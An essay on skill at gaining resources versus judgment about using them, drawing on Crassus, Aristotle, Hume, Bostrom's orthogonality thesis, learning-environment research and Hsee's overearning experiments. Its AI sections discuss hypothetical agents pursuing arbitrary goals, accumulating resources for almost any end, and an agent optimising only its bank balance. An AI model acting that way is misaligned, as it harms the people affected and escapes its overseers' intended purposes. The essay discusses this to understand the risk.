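# Instrumental competence without good ends in humans and AI agents

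## Skill at means and the choice of ends

Instrumental competence is skill at achieving whatever goal one has, including skill at gaining the money, influence or other resources the goal requires. People can have a great deal of it and still use what they gain badly, and so can AI agents, which are computer systems that plan and act towards a goal over many steps. Philosophers since antiquity have asked how independent this skill is of judgment about use, the ability to tell which uses of resources are worth choosing and to act on it. AI researchers discuss the same matter as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. People often confuse the question of whether great skill without good ends is possible with the question of how often it occurs.

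### The fortune of Crassus

Marcus Licinius Crassus, a Roman politician who died in 53 BC, built a fortune and used it badly. Plutarch reports in *Life of Crassus* that he began with no more than 300 talents (a talent was a large Greek unit of money) and owned 7,100 when he took stock before his last war. His wealth grew roughly twenty-four-fold even though he had given a tenth of his goods to the god Hercules and paid for three months of food for every Roman. Crassus bought estates that the general Sulla sold after putting the opponents who owned them to death. He also noticed how often Rome's heavy, crowded buildings burned or fell down. He acquired more than five hundred slaves who were architects and builders, then made offers on burning houses and those next door, whose frightened owners sold them for very little.

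Crassus sought influence with the same care. He prepared for every court case, including petty ones that Pompey, Caesar and Cicero did not want, and he greeted obscure citizens by name. He lent money to friends without interest but demanded repayment on the due date. When creditors stopped Caesar from leaving for a post in Spain, Crassus guaranteed 830 talents of his debts.

In 55 BC Crassus and Pompey took the consulship, Rome's highest office, by force. Their supporters ambushed a rival candidate before dawn and killed his torch-bearer. Crassus then drew Syria as his province, which gave him a base against Parthia, the empire to the east. Rome had a treaty with Parthia, and the decree giving him his command did not authorise a war there. He went to war anyway, at about sixty, because he wanted victories like those Caesar was winning in Gaul. The Parthians broke his army and killed him at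 sham peace talks. Plutarch puts the campaign's losses at twenty thousand dead and ten thousand captured.

Someone who says that Crassus used his resources badly could mean any of four things.

Crassus wanted conquests and a triumph and got neither. This was a failure of instrumental competence, since his skill at making money and allies did not carry over to generalship. Plutarch describes several mistakes. After first crossing the Euphrates, Crassus returned to Syria for the winter, which gave the Parthians time to prepare, and he spent those months weighing temple treasure when he should have been readying his troops. The king of Armenia offered him a route through mountains where Parthian cavalry could do little, but he declined it and later followed a guide who was working for the enemy onto an open plain.

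Crassus may have spent decades gathering means without deciding what they were for. He owned hundreds of builders but built no house except the one he lived in. He used to say that nobody was rich who could not support an army out of his own property. Plutarch objects that nobody can say how much wealth a war requires, so a man who measures his fortune that way has no point at which to stop. Late in life, Crassus conceived "a fresh and ardent passion" for trophies because Caesar had them. But Plutarch also describes a rivalry with Pompey that went back to their youth, which suggests that Crassus always wanted public standing and changed only how he pursued it. His frequent changes of side in politics fit this second account better, since Plutarch attributes them to self-interest.

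Crassus's ends may have been morally bad. His war on Parthia was an attempt to subdue people who had done Rome no wrong, which would still be an objection if he had won. In *Comparison of Nicias and Crassus*, a short essay comparing him with an Athenian general, Plutarch points out how much public opinion depended on results. When Caesar routed the Germans, Cato moved in the senate to hand him over to them for his breach of faith, but the people ignored Cato and offered sacrifices for fifteen days. Plutarch writes that those who praise Alexander the Great's expedition and blame that of Crassus "unfairly judge of a beginning by its end". The defeat is good evidence that Crassus was a poor general, but not evidence about whether conquest was a good goal.

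Finally, Crassus pursued acceptable ends by wrong means. Wanting to be rich or to hold office is not wrong in itself, but he got rich partly by buying the estates of executed men. Plutarch repeats a story that in southern Italy he added a man to the list of the condemned without Sulla's orders, merely to get his property. Whether a case like this also involves bad ends depends on how one describes the end. His end in going to war was bad if he wanted conquest, but it may have been acceptable if he wanted glory, which he might have sought by building aqueducts. In that case the war was a bad means, like his purchases of burning houses.

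A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake. "Good ends" can mean final ends that make the agent's own life go well, or ends that are morally good, meaning right with regard to everyone affected. An agent can have one kind without the other, as with a contented swindler or someone who wrecks his health in a just cause. When Crassus missed his ends or failed to settle them, he harmed himself and his soldiers. His bad ends and bad means harmed other people, and would have done so even if his own life had gone splendidly. The four complaints also leave out the person who settles on a harmless end, reaches it, and then finds that it does little for him. How common that is among the rich is an empirical question.

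### Aristotle and Hume on reasoning about ends

Plutarch says that Crassus followed the doctrines of Aristotle, which he studied under a teacher named Alexander. In book VI of his ethics, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever achieves the goal we have set ourselves. He says it deserves praise if the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad (W. D. Ross's translation, on IntraText). Crassus's scheme with the burning houses was clever in this sense.

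Practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence, is Aristotle's term for excellence in deliberating about how to live, and it includes having the right ends. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he holds that practical wisdom requires cleverness but is distinct from it. The two are easy to confuse because he also writes that virtue supplies the right mark and practical wisdom the right means, which makes practical wisdom sound like cleverness. His account of practical reasoning explains the difference. A person deciding what to do starts from a premise of the form "since the goal, the best thing, is such and such", and then looks for the steps that lead to it. Someone with a bad character can get every later step right, but in Aristotle's view wickedness deceives us about the starting point, which only a good person sees correctly. So a bad person can be extremely clever, but it is "impossible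 to be prudent without being good".

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", using "passions" for desires and emotions generally. In his view, people use reason to find out what is true and what leads to what, but reason does not supply ends. He allows only two ways in which a passion can be unreasonable (the passage is reproduced on Hume Texts Online). It can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person acting on it can choose means that will not achieve the end. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin for the sake of something slight.

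On Hume's account, we can use reason to fault Crassus for thinking the Parthian war would be easy and for his choice of route, but not for wanting the war. Hume could still condemn him for wanting it, because he thought that people make moral distinctions by some faculty other than reason.

Aristotle and Hume both accept that a person can be excellent at means and have terrible ends. Aristotle thinks such a person is mistaken about something, while Hume thinks there need be no mistake. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that better thinking will improve people's ends, since thinking can correct a mistake but may not change a mere preference. Yet Aristotle's account supports that hope less than one might expect, because he holds that good character gives a person the right ends, and that a wicked man who became cleverer would only get better at achieving wicked ones.

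### The orthogonality thesis

The modern statement of the separation comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (his term for a final end). His examples are artificial minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or making paperclips.

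Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is close to Aristotle's cleverness, and he deliberately leaves out practical wisdom. He explains the choice with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still plan flawlessly and so count as highly intelligent. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent who grasped them, an agent might be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom also thinks the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation, although it can draw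 support from it.

A reader who dislikes this use of "intelligence" can pick another word. Armstrong, who defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks "efficiency" would be a better term. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that encloses a star to collect its energy. An agent that can build one is no less powerful if we refuse to call it "intelligent" because its ends are unreasonable. That is a fair reason to use the thin definition if we are interested in what such agents would do. But the definition alone does not show that skill and ends are independent in practice, since traits with separate definitions can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

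The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system would lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that merely consulting them would cripple the agent. These exceptions do not include ordinary cases, such as an able person who wants glory.

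The thesis has two readings, and much of the disagreement about it comes from sliding between them.

On the possibility reading, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal in some possible agent. Arbital's wording is "there exists at least one possible agent such that", applied to the whole space of designs. Armstrong's restricted thesis is likewise that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that such a combination may be logically possible without being easy to build in practice.

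On the no-correlation reading, the thesis is that the intelligence of an agent that actually arises is little or no evidence about its goals. That is, P(G | L) is about equal to P(G), so the chance of a given goal G is about the same at every level of intelligence L. Whether this is true depends on what produces the agents. Evolution and upbringing produce people, and companies with particular purposes and methods produce AI systems. Armstrong expects AI designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he concludes that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

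The wording of the orthogonality thesis makes it easy to mistake a claim that any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal for a claim that the two are uncorrelated. Statisticians commonly use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, and "freely vary" suggests the same thing. Armstrong's proposal that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what goals an agent could have can be read either way, depending on how "could" is understood. Bostrom also remarks that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. This is a claim about likelihood, so it needs support beyond the mere possibility of such a machine.

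A numerical example clarifies what a single human case can show. The example is a count of the people with morally bad ends in three imaginary populations, each with 1,000 highly able people and 1,000 less able ones.

| Imagined population | Bad ends among 1,000 highly able people | Bad ends among 1,000 less able people | Is skill with bad ends possible? | Does ability tell us about ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
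| Ability goes with better ends | 10 | 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Ability makes no difference | 300 | 300 | Yes | No |
| Ability goes with worse ends | 300 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Crassus shows that great skill at gaining resources can go with bad ends. But all three populations contain somebody like him, so we can't infer from his existence which one we live in. If we had picked one able person at random and got a Crassus, that would be some evidence against the population where ability goes with better ends, because this result is thirty times as likely in either of the others. It would not distinguish between those two, which differ only in their less able members. However, Crassus was not picked at random; Plutarch wrote about him because his career was extraordinary and made a good moral lesson. A poor man with the same craving for conquest would not have raised an army or attracted a biographer,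 so bad ends are easiest to see in people who had the skill to act on them.

Adding more cases of the same kind does not help much. Armstrong opens by listing scientists and mathematicians he considers very humanitarian (Darwin), vindictive (Newton) or capable of genuine evil (Shirō Ishii). He says the examples "hint" that intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. Even that overstates the evidence, because the list has no comparison group of people who were not brilliant. It shows that brilliant people vary a great deal, which they would do in all three imaginary populations.

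The human cases also support only a small part of the possibility reading. Bostrom describes human minds as a tight cluster in a much larger space of possible minds, with Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours. Crassus wanted money and honour, which are among the most common human aims. His case shows that a person can be skilled without having good ends, but his ends were still of a familiar human sort. Showing that a skilled agent could have making paperclips as its final goal takes further argument about what kinds of mind are possible.

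### Why resources suit almost any end

Crassus's money would have been useful to him whatever he wanted, and Bostrom generalises the point. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final ends have reason to seek the same means, because those means make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Resources are a clear example. Bostrom argues that with good enough technology an agent could use matter, energy and time for almost any purpose, and that even one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32. Armstrong compares such means to what the political philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. The claim has limits, because acquiring resources takes effort or other resources, rivals may already hold them, and their value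 depends on what the agent can do with them. Within those limits, the pursuit of resources is weak evidence about final ends. Crassus could have spent his 7,100 talents on aqueducts as readily as on an invasion, and someone who had watched him only while he was gaining them would have had little evidence of which he would choose.

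## Why gaining resources is easier to learn than using them well

Money and influence are useful for almost any final end, so people with very different aims practise the same skills to get them. A merchant saving for a temple and one saving for a private army both need to judge prices and collect debts, and each can copy the other's methods. Once they start spending, they have much less to teach each other. This is one reason people learn to gain resources more easily than to use them well. Other reasons concern how quickly and clearly people discover their mistakes.

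### Learning from gains and learning from uses

When Crassus bought a burning house, he knew the price at once and could find out fairly soon what the rebuilt property was worth. Both figures were in money, so he could compare them directly. If he had paid too much, he could offer less at the next fire, and fires in Rome were frequent. Even if no buyer learned anything, competition would leave mostly good buyers after some years, because those who kept overpaying would run out of money and stop bidding.

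Suppose a rich Roman then spends his profits on educating his children. It takes decades to find out how they turn out, and he can't subtract the cost from the result because there is no agreed unit for measuring both. He never sees what they would have been like with a different tutor, and he won't have enough children to try many. No rival will put him out of business for choosing badly, so he can keep doing it until he dies, as long as he stays solvent. The people he pays also have a reason to tell him he has chosen well.

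The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if its feedback is missing or biased, according to the teaching blog Learning Spy (*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). His example of someone well placed to learn is a meteorologist, who knows a great deal about how weather develops and has current information to work from. His best-known wicked case is an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a man who is sure he can rely only on money might neglect his friends to earn more of it, and later find that he has nothing else to rely on.

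In a later paper with Lejarraga and Soyer, Hogarth distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they apply it (abstract quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). People's inferences are reliable only if the two settings match closely. The match is poor for someone who has spent thirty years learning what raises profits and then has to decide what to do with a fortune.

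Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why their fields viewed experts so differently, and found that the two of them mostly agreed. In their view, people develop sound intuitions only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that are correlated with the outcome, and if they get enough practice to learn those cues, with rapid and unequivocal feedback. A building about to collapse in a fire probably shows early signs of it, so a commander can learn to recognise them. Public information is unlikely to reveal how a particular stock will do, since the price would already reflect it.

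Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience had made people good at them. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, accountants and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, personnel selectors, college admissions officers and court judges did badly. Selectors and admissions officers decide who gets a limited number of jobs or places, which is quite close to deciding how to use a resource. Collins, in *Expertise*, a set of course notes, points out that they typically don't see how the people they choose perform. They also never learn how the people they turned down would have done.

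The stockbrokers on Shanteau's list don't fit a simple contrast between gaining resources and using them, because their job is to gain them. Collins similarly argues that even if good company mergers had recognizable signs, a manager would get few chances in a career to learn them. In fields like these, wealth is poor evidence of skill. If 1,000 investors each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them would beat it five years running by luck alone. People also get quick, clear feedback on some uses of money, such as buying shoes or dinner. The contrast therefore holds between the kinds of gaining that people repeat often, such as trading in a market, and the uses that matter most over a lifetime, which tend to be rare and slow to show results.

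Someone can plausibly be excellent at gaining resources and poor at using them well. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", or real skill in some of their activities but not in others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Confidence feels the same in both cases. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as sure about each new candidate. A successful trader who takes up politics or philanthropy won't have such statistics, so he is unlikely to lose his confidence either.

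High intelligence does not remove the problem. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise, which people get from experience and training, from intelligence, which they describe as pure reasoning ability. An intelligent person can still learn to judge how to use resources from other people's results, for instance by reading about what became of earlier donors' money. This takes more effort than watching one's own profits, and the evidence is usually weaker.

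This research applies only so far, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about matters of fact, such as whether a baby has an infection. People can learn from experience whether a use of resources served an end they already had, but they cannot learn in the same way whether the end was worth having. A conqueror who gets his triumph has succeeded by his own standard, so the feedback he receives encourages him to continue. On Hume's view, his end contains no mistake for feedback to correct, and on Aristotle's, he cannot see the mistake because of his character. Poor feedback therefore seems to explain why people fail to make their own lives go well better than it explains why they have morally bad ends. The people who could best tell a powerful man about the harm he does are usually those he has harmed, and he can often safely ignore them.

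### Resources multiplied by the worth of their use

A simple model helps show how much the gap matters. Let the outcome be R × v, where R is the amount of resources and v is the average worth of what the agent chooses to do with each unit.

| Resources (R) | Average worth of uses (v) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 100 | -1 | -100 |
| 200 | -1 | -200 |

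If an agent has 100 units of resources and puts each to a use of value v = 2, the outcome is 200. Doubling the resources raises the outcome to 400, and raising v to 5 instead raises it to 500. If v is -1, doubling the resources doubles the harm from 100 to 200.

Doubling either factor doubles the outcome, so these numbers do not show that judgment is more important than resources in general. Different numbers could have put the richer agent ahead. But v can be negative in this model and R cannot, so whether it is good that someone has become richer depends on the sign of v. Judgment also matters more as fortunes grow. Raising v by 1 adds 100 to the outcome of someone with 100 units, and 7,100 to that of someone with 7,100, which was Crassus's fortune in talents.

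The value of v depends on whose good we count. A contented swindler might have a v of 3 if we count only his own good, and -4 if we count the good of everyone affected. Giving him better judgment about his own good could easily make things worse for everyone affected.

The model leaves out falling returns. Sensible people fund their best uses first, so the second hundred units usually do less than the first. If the first hundred are worth 2 each and the next hundred only 1 each, doubling R brings the outcome to 300 instead of 400, and average v drops to 1.5. Sometimes returns rise instead, as with an aqueduct that carries no water until it is finished. The model also treats R and v as independent, although people learn by spending. Someone who has made small mistakes with 100 units may be better prepared for 200, and a rich person can pay for advice if they can tell good advisers from bad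 ones. The formula also omits any harm done while acquiring the resources.

Another difficulty is that v, unlike an account balance, can't be looked up. Working out that one use is worth 5 and another 2 is the hard part. Suppose a person can spend the coming year raising either R or v by ten per cent. The two are equally good in the model, but at the end of the year he can check whether R went up, and he will probably be unsure about v. This gives him a motive to work on R regardless of which would help him more.

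### Points, chocolates and jokes

Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, has tested what people do when their effort earns them something countable that they can trade for what they want. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee and colleagues call this a medium and define it as a token with no value in itself. Points and money are examples.

In one experiment by Hsee and colleagues, students could work for six minutes and receive a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and receive a gallon of pistachio. Most people prefer vanilla, so the shorter task was the natural choice. For other students, the six-minute task earned 60 points, which they could exchange for the vanilla, and the seven-minute task earned 100 points, which they could exchange for the pistachio. The points had no other use, but these students were more inclined to choose the longer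 task. It earned more points per minute (about 14 against 10), but anyone who preferred vanilla would be working longer for a flavor they liked less.

Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and found that a medium can create two others. It can make an uncertain outcome look certain, as when someone is sure to receive points but the points only buy a chance at a prize. It can also make falling returns look steady. Suppose each hour of work earns ten points and ten points buy a meal. The fourth meal in a day is worth far less than the first, but the worker sees four equal gains.

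Preferring more money is often more reasonable than preferring more of these points. The students could exchange their points only once, for ice cream, whereas people can keep money for years and buy almost anything with it, including things they don't yet know they'll want. So although the experiment shows that people can pursue a medium at the expense of what it buys, someone who takes the higher salary may not be doing this.

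People can make a related mistake when buying something. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) gives Hsee's example of a shopper who compares two televisions side by side and pays more for the sharper picture. At home, with only one television, the difference is no longer noticeable. *Hedonomics*, a review of research on getting more happiness out of what people already have, includes this mismatch between choosing and consuming among its main topics. The example is also a small instance of Hogarth's two settings, since the buyer learns about the televisions in a shop but uses one at home.

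In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and three co-authors tested whether people earn more than they can use even when they have no reason to. According to the description Bownds (2013) quotes, the experiment had two five-minute phases. In the earning phase, participants could relax and listen to piano music, or press a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood, which stood for work. High earners received a chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners one for every 120. In the second phase, they could eat what they had earned. They knew from the start that they could not take leftovers home, so they had no reason to earn chocolates for later or for somebody else.

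Chicago Booth Review reports that high earners collected 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3 of them, while low earners collected 2.5. Hsee and his co-authors concluded that people tend to work until they are tired instead of stopping when they have enough, which they call mindless accumulation. They based this partly on how little the rate of pay affected the amount of work. To earn four chocolates each, high earners would have needed 80 presses and low earners 480. The averages imply that they made about 215 and 300, so the high earners did only about 28 per cent less work even though they could earn six times as fast.

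However, the low earners are weaker evidence than the high earners. They would have had to press the button 1.6 times a second for the whole five minutes to get four chocolates, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped at four if four had been easy to earn. The high earners pressed more than 80 times on average, although they could have stopped at 80 and listened to the music.

The next experiment used jokes because the researchers could require people to consume them. Participants earned jokes and then had to see all of them within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had too little time to enjoy each one. The best number was 6.6 on average, which allows about 27 seconds per joke. People who started work without further instruction earned 11.3, which leaves 16 seconds. Those who first had to think about how many they wanted to earn stopped at 6.9 and reported being significantly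 happier at the end.

These people evidently had the judgment they needed, since one question was enough to make them use it. That is encouraging, but jokes are familiar, and the participants found out within minutes whether they had earned too many. Asking someone how much money he wants for the next forty years is unlikely to work as well. The chocolate study may also show a limit to the remedy. According to HuffPost, participants predicted how many chocolates they would eat, and the high earners' average prediction was 3.75. If they made that prediction before starting work, as HuffPost's account suggests, it did not stop them from earning nearly three times as many. The question in the joke experiment was about how many to earn, which is closer to making a plan.

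Another version of the experiment limited how much people could earn. *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people with a cap worked less and were happier. A cap only removes options, so it would not help someone who always stopped at the right point. The improvement is therefore further evidence that people were working past that point.

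A later paper, *When enough is not enough* (2020), found overearning again in two laboratory experiments where participants' pay depended on what they did. Greedier people overearned more. A survey of 297 people suggested that this was because they cared more about pursuing wealth, not because they minded the work less. In the second experiment, 133 of the 185 participants returned for another session. They overearned less the second time, so people do learn from having earned too much. But they still overearned, and few people outside a laboratory can repeat their working life.

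Economists could reply that saving more than one expects to need is reasonable when the future is uncertain. A worker with an unpredictable income has to save more than one with a steady salary to be equally safe. Even the chocolate earners could not be sure how hungry they would be, and they could not earn more once the eating phase began. Earning five or six chocolates when they expected to eat four would have been a sensible precaution. Earning almost eleven is harder to defend this way. But people may have brought into the laboratory a habit of accumulating that serves them well elsewhere, where they can keep what they don't use and may need it in an emergency. Hsee thinks the habit may be old. He told Chicago Booth Review that our ancestors had to accumulate enough to survive, whereas productivity is now so high that we don't need to work so hard.

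Hsee claims only that the results might apply directly to real life. The broad trend in working hours is compatible with his suggestion. According to Chicago Booth Review, output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. By 2012, people content with what the average worker produced in 1950 could have worked fewer than 500 hours a year. These figures don't show how much of the extra work was a mistake, because much of the extra output went on things people had good reason to want, such as better medicine, and many workers can't choose their hours or did not see their pay rise as fast as output.

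### When the measure becomes the target

The students who chose more points had started to treat a measure of success as the goal. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tended to break down once authorities used them to control the economy. The usual summary is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

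The R × v model shows how this works with money. As long as v is positive and stays the same, the agent with more resources gets the better outcome, so R is a good measure. Suppose someone who earns 100 and has a v of 2 is offered a job that pays 200. The hours are so long that he would have no time to see his family or think about what to buy, and his v would fall to 0.5. The job would double his income but halve his outcome, from 200 to 100. Income is informative when people with more of it are otherwise much like people with less. It becomes misleading when someone chooses jobs by income alone, because he will accept any loss of v in exchange for a gain in R. The same can happen with an AI agent whose only score is its bank balance.

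Choosing another measure often recreates the problem. A donor who stops counting dollars given and starts counting schools built may end up with buildings that have no teachers. A measure is most useful to people who remember its purpose and occasionally check whether it still tracks that purpose, but checking requires the kind of judgment that the measure was supposed to replace.

### Aristotle on wealth without limit

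In book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle gives a much older account of how people come to pursue money without limit. He distinguishes two kinds of wealth-getting. One is part of running a household and means securing enough of what its members need to live well. This kind has a limit, because wealth in this sense is a stock of tools, and no craft needs tools of unlimited number or size. He rejects a line by the poet and lawgiver Solon that human wealth has no fixed limit.

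The other kind of wealth-getting grew out of exchange. At first, people bartered what they had too much of for what they lacked, which was still a way of meeting needs. They adopted coins because these were easier to carry and measure, and then some of them learned to trade for profit. Such a trader starts and ends with money, so he never reaches a point where he has what he came for. Aristotle mentions Midas, who had all the gold he could want and nothing to eat. He thinks people confuse the two kinds because both involve the same property, and a man storing grain for his family looks much like a man storing it to sell.

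His explanation depends on the difference between means and ends. A doctor wants to bring about as much health as he can, but he gives only as much medicine as health requires. In the same way, the end that money serves limits how much of it a person seeks, but there is no such limit when money itself becomes the end.

By this account, seeking money without a stopping point is not always a sign of confusion. Someone whose final end is to prevent as many deaths as possible could use any amount of money, just as Aristotle's doctor could always wish for more health. A household facing an uncertain future cannot know exactly how much is enough, but it can estimate and add a margin. Aristotle's complaint is about people who never ask what the money is for.

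He offers two reasons why they don't ask. Some are anxious about staying alive and give little thought to living well, and since their desires have no limit, they want unlimited means of satisfying them. Others aim at a good life but think it consists of bodily pleasures, which cost money, so they turn every skill into a way of making money. For example, a general or a doctor starts working for the fee when he should be trying to win or to heal.

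Modern research gives some support to the idea that desires keep growing. *The pursuit of happiness* uses reinforcement learning, in which a simulated agent learns from rewards which actions to take. It concludes that getting used to what one has, and comparing it with other outcomes, can help an agent learn and behave adaptively. If people evolved these habits for that reason, the habits that help them get things would also make them slow to feel that they have enough.

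Aristotle also tells a story about the philosopher Thales, who was skilled at making money but did not make it his aim. People had mocked Thales for being poor and said his poverty proved philosophy useless. One winter, he worked out from his knowledge of the stars that the next olive harvest would be large, and he put down small deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios while nobody else wanted them. At harvest time, everyone needed a press at once, and he hired them out at whatever price he liked. Aristotle says he did it to show that philosophers could easily be rich if they wanted to, but that wealth is not what they care about.

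## What wealthy people's money does for their own lives

Thales was poor although he knew how to get rich, so his critics could not judge his skill by his poverty. Wealth is not reliable evidence of skill either, because some rich people had little to do with gaining their money. Researchers mostly study the rich because money is far easier to count than instrumental competence is to measure. An heir who wastes a fortune may lack both skill and judgment, in which case we can't learn from him how much the two can differ in one person.

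### Wealth as a sign of skill

About a quarter of millionaires name inheritance as a main source of their wealth. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, analysed two surveys of 4,155 millionaires in 17 countries. In one survey 12.5 per cent named a spouse or partner as a main source, and in the other 18.4 per cent did. Respondents could name several sources, and about half named savings from their earnings, so many of these fortunes were probably a mixture. About a third named profit from property, which may sound earned but can involve luck, because a person can make it by owning a house while prices rise.

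Wages look like a better sign of skill, since employers have a reason to pay for it. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test they all took for compulsory military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than the scores of about 84 per cent of men. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less. In a press release, the University of Amsterdam (2023) suggested that luck "probably plays a major role", along with the social environment a person is born into.

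The plateau may exist only in Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, ran the same comparison on Finnish conscripts and their earnings at ages 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar below the top tenth of earners, but within the top tenth the Finnish scores kept rising, and rose faster towards the top. Terviö considered whether the two countries divide salaries from business income differently, and whether future top earners in Sweden had made less effort on the test, but found no convincing explanation. A larger study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners in both countries scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and hardly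 any of them had very low scores.

Even the Finnish figures support only a weak inference from money to ability. In Terviö's data, 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. That band should hold about 4 per cent of men, so top earners were roughly seven times as likely as other men to be in it, but most top earners scored lower. The inference from ability to money is weaker still, since these figures imply that only about 7 per cent of the men in the highest band became top earners.

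A cognitive test measures only part of instrumental competence. A superb negotiator with average test scores would still be good at getting money. Finnish conscripts also answer a personality questionnaire on traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, and Terviö found that those scores rose with earnings in much the same way. But pay can also rise without any change in skill. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must* that wages in Swedish finance had surged even though the people working there were no more talented than before, either on average or at the top.

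So we can't assume that what is true of rich people is true of competent people. Suppose half the people in a sample earned their fortunes by skill and half inherited them, and that 10 per cent of the earners and 40 per cent of the heirs use their money badly. The rate for the whole sample would be 25 per cent, two and a half times the rate among the earners. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that separate people by how they got their money.

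### Income and happiness

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. The data came from 33,391 employed American adults, whose phones prompted them several times a day to rate how they felt at that moment.

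Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, found that average happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same gain. The plateau that Kahneman and Deaton had reported exists only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose happiness stops improving at about $100,000. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rises faster above that income than below it. Kahneman and Deaton missed the continued rise because they asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happiest possible answers, so the questions could distinguish only degrees of misery.

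The effect is small, however. Median happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is a difference of about four doublings, so each doubling of income corresponded to a little over one point. The correlation was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's average happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues point out that other circumstances have small effects too. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had twice the effect of being married, about the same effect as the weekend, and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

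These results compare different people at one time, so they don't show how a pay rise would affect any one person. Happier people are also more likely to get promoted, which may explain some of the correlation.

People differ more in how satisfied they are with their lives overall. Killingsworth compared the same American workers with two groups of very wealthy people from earlier studies, one of millionaires around the world and the other from the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that the wealthy groups were also significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. Killingsworth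 takes the results as evidence against the worry that "we're not chasing what really makes us happy".

That counts against the view that the rich are generally miserable. But researchers did not ask the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment, and people judging their lives as a whole may count their fortunes as a success. There is also little evidence about the very richest people. The only Forbes sample that Donnelly and colleagues found in the literature had 49 people, drawn from the 1983 list.

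### Millionaires who earned their money and millionaires who inherited it

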